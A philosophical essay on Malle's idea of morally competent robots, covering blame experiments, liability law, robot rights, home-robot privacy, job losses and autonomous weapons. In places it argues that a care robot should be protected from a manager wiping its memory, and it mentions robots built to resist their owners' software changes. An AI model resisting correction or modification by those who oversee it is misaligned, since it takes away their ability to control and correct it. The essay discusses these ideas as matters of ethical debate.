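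The retribution gap may not need closing. Danaher admits that people who believe in retribution want the guilty to suffer, and here no guilty person escapes punishment. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further, arguing that the intuitions behind the desire for retribution are unreliable. Malle's theory fits this reply well, because if blame exists to improve behaviour, an unsatisfied wish for revenge matters little morally. But angry people can still do damage. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation. Danaher worries that people may instead pick a human scapegoat, which in a hospital might be the technician who last serviced the robot.

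It could be even worse if people were content to blame the robot. Danaher describes research by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more independently, and a study by Hinds and colleagues in which people held robots less responsible when they looked less human. He warns that manufacturers could exploit these tendencies to draw blame away from themselves. A robot that has a face, apologises for the broken wrist and humbly accepts criticism would draw blame very effectively, so improving the moral communication Malle wants would also make it easier for a company to hide its own fault.

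### Keeping humans responsible

Some writers think responsibility should stay with humans however capable robots become. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller argued in 2008 that we should describe computer systems in ways that keep them tied to the people who make and use them, because calling a system a moral agent makes those people harder to see. Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that robots are property whose goals people choose, so we shouldn't treat them as persons or let their owners pass responsibility on to them. Amanda Sharkey also thinks humans must remain responsible for what robots do.

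These writers are right about who should answer to the victim, and Malle can agree with them. When a human nurse injures a patient through carelessness, her manager can reprimand her and the hospital can still pay the patient. The head nurse could likewise correct the robot while the director answered for the staffing. Malle goes too far, though, in suggesting that responsibility might shift "fully" to a robot once it acts independently of its programmers and operators. People still chose to build it, buy it and leave it with a patient who couldn't get away.

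Someone could also volunteer to be responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. Danaher discusses a similar idea, borrowed from military command, in which senior managers would answer for the robots their company releases. Asking for a volunteer seems fairer than blaming a manager who never agreed to it, and it gives that person a strong reason to test the robot first. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make her guilty of whatever the robot later does. If she took every reasonable precaution, she may owe an injured patient an apology and compensation without deserving punishment.

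Lawmakers have mostly dealt with compensation. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Manufacturers must pay for death, injury or property damage caused by a defective product, even if they weren't careless. Judges deciding whether a robot was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it was sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which comes close to answering Matthias directly.

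The injured person normally has to prove the defect and show that it caused the harm, but a court can presume either if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer can avoid paying by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence leaves a small gap in liability, although member states may remove it in some circumstances.

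In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an artificial intelligence system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The European rules would probably help the woman with the broken wrist if her lawyer could show that the robot was defective. They would do less for a woman whom the robot lifted against her will but did not injure, even though it wronged both women in the same way. The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so the second woman would need some other legal claim.

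### How people in fact blame robots

Malle's proposal assumes that people will blame robots. Kahn and colleagues tested this in 2012 with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Forty students each spent about 15 minutes with it and played a game for a 20-dollar prize. Robovie misjudged each student's score and unfairly denied them the money. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held it morally accountable to some degree. They considered it less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

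Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, compared how people judge humans and robots. In two online experiments, 316 people read about a human or a robot who could save four people by an action that would kill a fifth person. Some judged whether the action was permissible before they learned what the human or robot did. Others learned the decision first and judged whether it was wrong. Everyone then rated how much blame the decision deserved.

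| Judgement | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing one to save four is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| It was wrong to sacrifice one | 49% | 13% |
| It was wrong to do nothing | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for sacrificing one, out of 100 | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Average blame for doing nothing, out of 100 | 18.2 | 31.8 |

People blamed the human about three times as much for acting as for doing nothing, but blamed the robot only slightly more for acting. The robot got less blame than the human for sacrificing someone and more for letting the four die.

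Later research has mostly supported this difference, but three further studies in *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, which the 2015 averages didn't show. The people in these studies also seemed to picture a mechanical-looking robot when they read the word "robot". *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found parallel patterns of blame for robots in Japan and the United States.

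People sometimes expect a robot to consider who is at fault as well as how many people it can save. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which a robot had to rescue somebody. People judged it more favourably when it saved one innocent victim of an accident than when it saved the two people who had caused it. A web survey of about 19,000 people repeated the result. These findings count against reading the earlier results as evidence that people simply want robots to save as many lives as possible.

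Another difference is more awkward for Malle. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. If so, a robot nurse that acted for good reasons but was unlucky might get little credit for them. Kim and Hinds's research is more encouraging, because people blamed a delivery robot less when it explained what it was doing.

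Because people blamed robots for not acting, a manufacturer might conclude that its care robot should act when in doubt. That could be the wrong conclusion for the robot on the ward, since lifting a frightened woman is very different from saving four lives. The experiments also don't test whether blame improves a robot's behavior, as Malle hopes. Students in the Robovie experiment could complain about the lost 20 dollars, but nobody measured whether their complaints made the robot judge the next student more fairly.

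### Obligations and rights

If a robot can have obligations and answer to criticism, we may owe it something in return. Malle suggests that as robots become more morally competent, especially in judgement and decision making, it "may well be unethical to deny them all moral standing". A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake. Malle expects robots' rights to be limited and to depend on their role, so a robot carer might have different rights from a robot repair assistant.

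The usual objection is that moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby knows no norms and can't respond to criticism, but anyone who hurts her wrongs her. A robot nurse might have all five elements of moral competence and feel nothing. If so, neither being switched off for a week nor working every night for ten years would be unpleasant for it. Malle could reply that people can frustrate a robot's goals even if it has no feelings, but a chess program also has a goal in that sense, and people don't wrong it by closing it when it is about to win.

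The objection seems right about rights that protect a being's own interests. Human workers have a right to rest because they get tired and a right to pay because they need money to live. Obligations alone wouldn't give a robot these needs. But some protections exist for the sake of other people. Judges have secure jobs so that a government can't sack them for an inconvenient verdict, and this mainly benefits the people who appear in court. Similarly, a robot that has to report abuse in a care home needs protection from a manager who wants to wipe its memory. This protection benefits the residents, so the robot should have it even if it has no moral standing.

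Calling such protections the robot's rights could let a manufacturer claim that the robot had a right to privacy and refuse to show its records to the injured woman's lawyer. If the protection belongs to the patients instead, they or their representatives can decide when to waive it.

Sparrow points out that a robot able to take full responsibility would have to be able to suffer when punished, which would make it a moral person whose death in battle we would have to mourn as we mourn a soldier's. Armies would then lose their main reason for building it. Hospitals would face the same problem, since they want robots that can work every night without pay, and it would be wrong to treat a person that way. Malle's kind of blame avoids this difficulty as long as the robot can learn from criticism without suffering. If engineers had good evidence that a robot could suffer, it would deserve protection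 even if it were bad at its job.

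## Concerns that moral competence would and would not resolve

Malle claimed only that moral competence might be a prerequisite for settling some ethical concerns about robots. We can find out which ones by imagining a robot that always acts well towards the people it meets and asking whether each concern would disappear. If such a robot worked on a ward, nobody would need to worry that it might lift patients against their will. But a carer who had lost her job to it would still be out of work, however well it treated her former patients.

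This test shows whether the robot's good conduct would be enough to remove a concern, but not whether moral competence is necessary to remove it. For example, a robot that always acted well would not bruise people by lifting them roughly, but a limit on its force would also prevent most of those bruises.

In the table, "created" covers concerns that arise or grow mainly because the robot is competent.

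| Group | Concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Obeying immoral orders | A robot that always acts well refuses them. |
| Removed | Handling people against their will | It stops when somebody refuses. |
| Removed | Weakening norms | It rejects a theft instead of asking which box to steal. |
| Reduced | Objectification | It treats people with respect, but some want recognition from a human. |
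| Reduced | Loss of liberty | It interferes less often, but sensible people disagree about when it should. |
| Reduced | Deception | It is honest about what it is, but a small child may not believe it. |
| Reduced | Excessive trust | It admits the limits it knows about, but it can't detect them all. |
| Reduced | Responsibility gap | It can explain itself and improve, but it can't pay damages. |
| Reduced | Loss of privacy | It keeps confidences, but a company may hold its recordings. |
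| Reduced | Disagreement over norms | It can learn a household's norms, but somebody must decide whose norms win. |
| Reduced | Lethal use | It may commit fewer war crimes, but a machine still decides whom to kill. |
| Untouched | Loss of human contact | A manager can still employ fewer carers. |
| Untouched | Manufacturer's control | The company can still change the robot or switch it off. |
| Untouched | Job losses | Kindness to patients doesn't give a carer her job back. |
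| Untouched | Unequal access | Good conduct doesn't make the robot cheaper. |
| Created | Children's attachment | A kind, patient robot is easier for a child to love. |
| Created | Loss of practice in caring | Relatives can hand over care with a clear conscience. |
| Created | Informing on people | A robot that recognises a violation can report it to an employer. |
| Created | Shielding companies from blame | A robot that apologises well draws blame away from its maker. |
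| Created | Robot rights | If a robot has obligations, people may owe it something in return. |

Moral competence would fully resolve few of these concerns, because it affects only the robot's own decisions. People would still decide who keeps the robot's recordings, how much it costs and which staff it replaces.

### A confidence and a recording

A widow who has stopped taking her heart tablets may not want her companion robot to tell everyone. A robot with no idea of confidentiality might mention it to the neighbour who brings her post. A rule against ever repeating what she says would be no better, since the robot would then have to stay silent when a paramedic asked why she had collapsed. The robot therefore needs moral competence to protect her privacy properly, but moral competence isn't enough. If the manufacturer has a recording of what she said, its employees can listen to it without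 asking the robot.

When an owner of 1X's humanoid robot NEO books a company employee to steer it through an unfamiliar chore, the employee sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head. The owner has to schedule the session and give the employee access, and lights on the robot's ears change colour while a human is in control. 1X also promises to blur people and let owners put rooms out of bounds. But SMARTmania points out that blurring people doesn't hide letters on a table, and that NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

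1X also records these sessions so that the robot can learn from them, according to Sandoval's *Humanoid home robots are on the market* (2026). Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, described this to the Wall Street Journal as a social contract with buyers, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he said. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports that owners can opt out and that the company says it doesn't sell the data. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, Børnich also called any breach of privacy in such systems "absolutely unforgivable". An automatically written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025),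 classed the robot as a risk to privacy but reported no harm.

In San Francisco, the start-up Tau Robotics sends a humanoid robot, steered by a human, to clean people's flats for $30. *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the robot's cameras record the rooms and what the residents do, and that customers can't turn the recording off during the cleaning. The price is low partly because the company uses the recordings to train its models. A customer may think this a fair exchange, but her flatmate may not have agreed to be recorded.

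People already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* acknowledges. A human cleaner can also read the letters on the table, but she doesn't normally leave with a video of them, and nobody can hack into her memory remotely, as they can with a robot. Godwin (2026), in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, reports that one user gained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company DJI, which fixed the problem in February 2026. Making the vacuum cleaners morally competent would not have prevented this.

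Remote control also bypasses whatever moral competence a robot has. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who imagined police with a warrant making a 1X operator use the robot to search an absent owner's wallet and diary. The user conceded that this would be technically possible but not legal. A morally competent robot might refuse to read the diary, but under remote control the operator makes that decision.

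The best protection is therefore for the company not to have the recordings. Engineers can design the robot to process pictures on board and delete them the same day, at least when it doesn't need them later. Amazon took a smaller step with its home robot Astro, which sends maps of the home to the company's computers but includes no pictures or video in the map data. Amazon chose that limit itself, and customers depend on it to keep to it.

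### What the manufacturer can change

A company can also change a robot after the customer has decided to trust it. 1X promises on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot will grow in capability over time. Updates could add useful skills, such as folding shirts, but they could also change how the robot treats people. If a daughter checked in January that a robot was honest with her father, that may no longer be true in June. Independent testers would have to retest the robot after every update that could affect its conduct, and tell her if the results had got worse.

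The United States has no coherent set of rules for humanoid robots in the home, according to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*. A customer injured by a robot may have to prove that its design was unreasonably dangerous. In the article, an American litigator asks what counts as the "design" if the robot's decision-making keeps changing after the sale.

Commercial aims can corrupt a robot less visibly than a bad update. Suppose the companion's manufacturer starts earning a commission from a chain of pharmacies. The manufacturer could have the robot mention that chain first whenever the widow runs out of tablets, without ever making it lie. A competent robot that was free to act on its judgement would tell her about the cheaper shop next door, so the manufacturer has a reason to take away that freedom.

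Finally, the company may close. If the companion depends on the manufacturer's computers, it will stop working when they do, however well it has treated the widow. Moral competence would not prevent this. At most, a morally competent robot could warn her and help her look for someone else, and she would miss it more than she would miss a bad companion.

Robot companies do fail. Fortune (2025) refers to iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, as bankrupt. When a company fails, customers could also lose control of their data. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to sell or transfer personal information as part of a merger or bankruptcy, and to change the policy at any time. The policy is mainly about 1X's website and doesn't mention NEO's recordings, so it may not cover them, but a buyer would be wise to ask what happens to the recordings if the company is sold or fails. A regulator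 could also require manufacturers to set aside money to keep care robots running until their users have found other care.

### Whose norms?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens objects that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program into a machine. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise his argument, this makes the attempt to build moral machines pointless.

Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree on a great many moral questions. Every plausible moral theory condemns killing for fun, and medicine has principles that most doctors accept. Where people disagree, they still have to make decisions, and nobody thinks that nurses should stop work until philosophers agree. They conclude that disagreement makes it harder to know how to build a moral machine, but isn't a reason to avoid building one.

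Malle can also reply that a robot raised among people needs no ethical theory, since most children learn to behave without choosing between Kant and utilitarianism. This largely answers Tonkens, but the robot would still face disagreements between and within communities.

Disagreements between communities may be easier to handle than they seem. Suppose a hospital's norm is to tell a patient first about a grave diagnosis, but in her family's community the relatives hear it first and decide what to tell her. A robot that had learned only one of these norms would wrong some patients. A morally competent robot could ask the patient before her results arrived how much she would want to know and who else should be told. Many people from either community would accept her answer.

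The robot's choice is harder when people in the same home disagree about how to treat one another. For example, a grandfather, the parents and two sons might all expect the daughter to clear the table while her brothers sit and talk. By Malle's definition this expectation is a norm of the household, but the daughter thinks it is unfair. If the robot reminds her to clear the table, it takes the majority's side. If it asks her brothers to help, it takes hers, and her father may return it. If it clears the table itself, it would end that evening's quarrel but would not teach the boys to share the work.

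Formosa and Ryan note that users, manufacturers or regulators could choose a robot's moral settings. If users choose, a father may pick settings that his daughter has to live with. A manufacturer's default would apply in every home, however much the families differ. Regulators answer to voters in a democracy, but they don't know the individual families and may want the robot to enforce the government's ideas about family life.

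Combining legal limits with household choice would probably work best. The law could set minimum rules that no user can switch off, such as a ban on helping anyone hit or lock up a member of the household. Above that minimum, the people who live with the robot could choose its settings, and the manufacturer would have to publish the defaults. People would argue about the minimum too, but they already argue about the rules for human nurses and still manage to write them. This arrangement would not settle what the robot should do about the dirty plates. The robot could reasonably leave them to the family and not nag the girl.

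Van Wynsberghe and Robbins raise the further objection that a robot's consistency is an advantage only if we know the moral truth in advance. A robot that is consistently wrong about something will mistreat everyone it meets in the same way. This counts strongly against claims that robots will be better moral reasoners than humans, but Malle's argument requires only that a robot be good enough for its role. Such a robot could still make serious mistakes, so the people it works with need a way to object and to get its settings changed.

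### Who loses work and who gets the robots

If a robot fills a care post that has been vacant for a year, no carer loses her job. But the same robot could also do the work of a carer who still works there, and an employer short of money has a reason to replace her.

Some jobs may move instead of disappearing. A commentator in The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO mainly as a way for humans to work remotely in homes, hotels and elder-care facilities. This could help disabled workers who can't travel, but it could also let employers replace local cleaners with people in countries where wages are lower. According to SMARTmania, NEO learns from its operators, so they may be training the software that replaces them.

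A robot that treats everyone well cannot prevent job losses. It could be polite to a cleaner who is being made redundant, and even tell the manager that the residents will miss her, but the manager decides whether she stays. Retraining and redundancy pay would help her far more than the robot's politeness.

Tonkens is also concerned about the cost of developing moral machines, and suggests that the billions might do more good in health care or public education. Formosa and Ryan reply that society can pay for both, and that we don't usually ask a field of research to prove that it is the best use of the money. That is a fair defence of research, but it doesn't help a nursing home with a fixed budget, where money spent on robots isn't available for wages.

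For now, the main inequality is that few people can afford a humanoid. 1X charges $20,000 for NEO, or $499 a month, and planned to deliver mainly in the United States in 2026 and to other markets from 2027. Unitree's R1 is cheaper, at $4,900, according to a litigator writing on Mondaq. None of these robots can yet look after a frail person alone, so people who can't afford one are not missing much care.

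The inequality could reverse if the robots improve. A subscription at $499 a month costs about $6,000 a year, far less than the wages of a full-time carer, and a local authority responsible for thousands of old people would be strongly tempted by the saving. Rich people could then pay for human company while poor people got a machine, and the authority could defend this by pointing out that the machine was patient, honest and punctual.

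That defence would be partly right, because a good robot might be better than a carer with only ten minutes to spare. But a poor man would still have less choice than a rich one about who washes him and whom he talks to. Giving him a good robot doesn't make the arrangement fair if he would prefer a human.

### Robots that kill

Moral competence matters most obviously when a robot carries a weapon. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous robots could avoid some of soldiers' failings. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe his view, these robots would not rape or pillage in the villages they captured, and engineers would program them to follow the laws of war. Malle similarly suggested that a strict ban on killing by machines might rest partly on their limited moral competence, so the case for the ban could change if robots upheld the law as reliably as humans do.

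Arkin and his colleagues have proposed a design for such a robot, which Formosa and Ryan outline. The laws of war constrain what the robot may do, and its software checks each action against them. A component called the ethical adaptor can revise these constraints based on the results of the robot's actions, but only by making them stricter. If the robot fired at a farmhouse and then found a family inside, it could become more careful about farmhouses, but no experience could make it less careful. This is a sensible precaution in a machine that learns, although a robot whose constraints only get stricter may eventually stop firing altogether.

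The best reason to accept Arkin's argument is that soldiers commit atrocities, often out of anger or fear. A robot also has no life to lose, so it can wait to see whether a stranger is armed in situations where a frightened soldier would shoot. For civilians, this restraint matters more than whether they face a human or a machine.

One objection is that a robot may not get accurate information about who is a combatant. A man crossing a field at night with something long on his shoulder could be carrying a rifle or a spade. Better sensors would help the robot tell which, but they would help less if the man has a rifle and is about to surrender, because the robot would have to understand what he intends.

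A different objection would apply even if the robot were never mistaken. Formosa and Ryan report Sparrow's (2016) view that using autonomous weapons expresses disrespect for the humanity of our enemies. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, however well it decides, because a human should at least have to make that decision.

It is unclear how much ordinary warfare this objection would also condemn. An artillery crew may kill soldiers it never sees, and nobody considers whether each of them should die. Sparrow's supporters could answer that the crew still chose to fire at that place and time. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to a particular valley has also made a choice, so the difference seems to be one of degree. If autonomous weapons spared thousands of civilians, it would be hard to insist on human soldiers out of respect for the people being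 killed.

A more practical weakness of Arkin's argument is that an army controls its robots' software, so a government that wanted to massacre a village could remove the constraints. With human soldiers, it would have to find enough who would obey, and some might refuse or talk to a journalist. Malle hoped that robots would refuse immoral orders without fear, but a robot can't refuse an order to install new software unless its makers have built it to resist its owners, and few armies would buy such a weapon.

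This is a good reason for a treaty against autonomous weapons, whatever one thinks about respect. Formosa and Ryan rightly add that it isn't a reason to oppose moral competence in a robot that helps people out of bed.

### What the word "moral" can hide

The roboticist Noel Sharkey has called the word "moral" a linguistic Trojan horse because it brings in many human ideas that are not part of how a computer system works. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote him to support their worry that the word misleads buyers about a robot's feelings. The word could also distract buyers from concerns unrelated to the robot's conduct. A buyer who sees "morally competent" on the box may assume that someone has already checked the ethics, and not ask where the robot's recordings go.

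Malle's approach makes this more likely, because he wanted the answers to ethical questions about robots to depend on their moral competences. That works well for deciding whether a robot should obey every order, but badly for questions about job losses, prices and the manufacturer's bankruptcy, which don't depend much on what the robot knows about right and wrong. Somebody who followed his advice strictly might never ask those questions.

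Calling the machines "safe" rather than "moral", as van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that never hurts anyone may still send video of a user's bedroom to its manufacturer.

It would be better to use "moral competence" only for what testers have examined, and to require companies to answer the other questions separately. The son could then read on the box that the robot had passed tests of honesty and of respect for refusals and, below that in the same size type, that the company keeps the robot's video for two years and can end the service with a month's notice.
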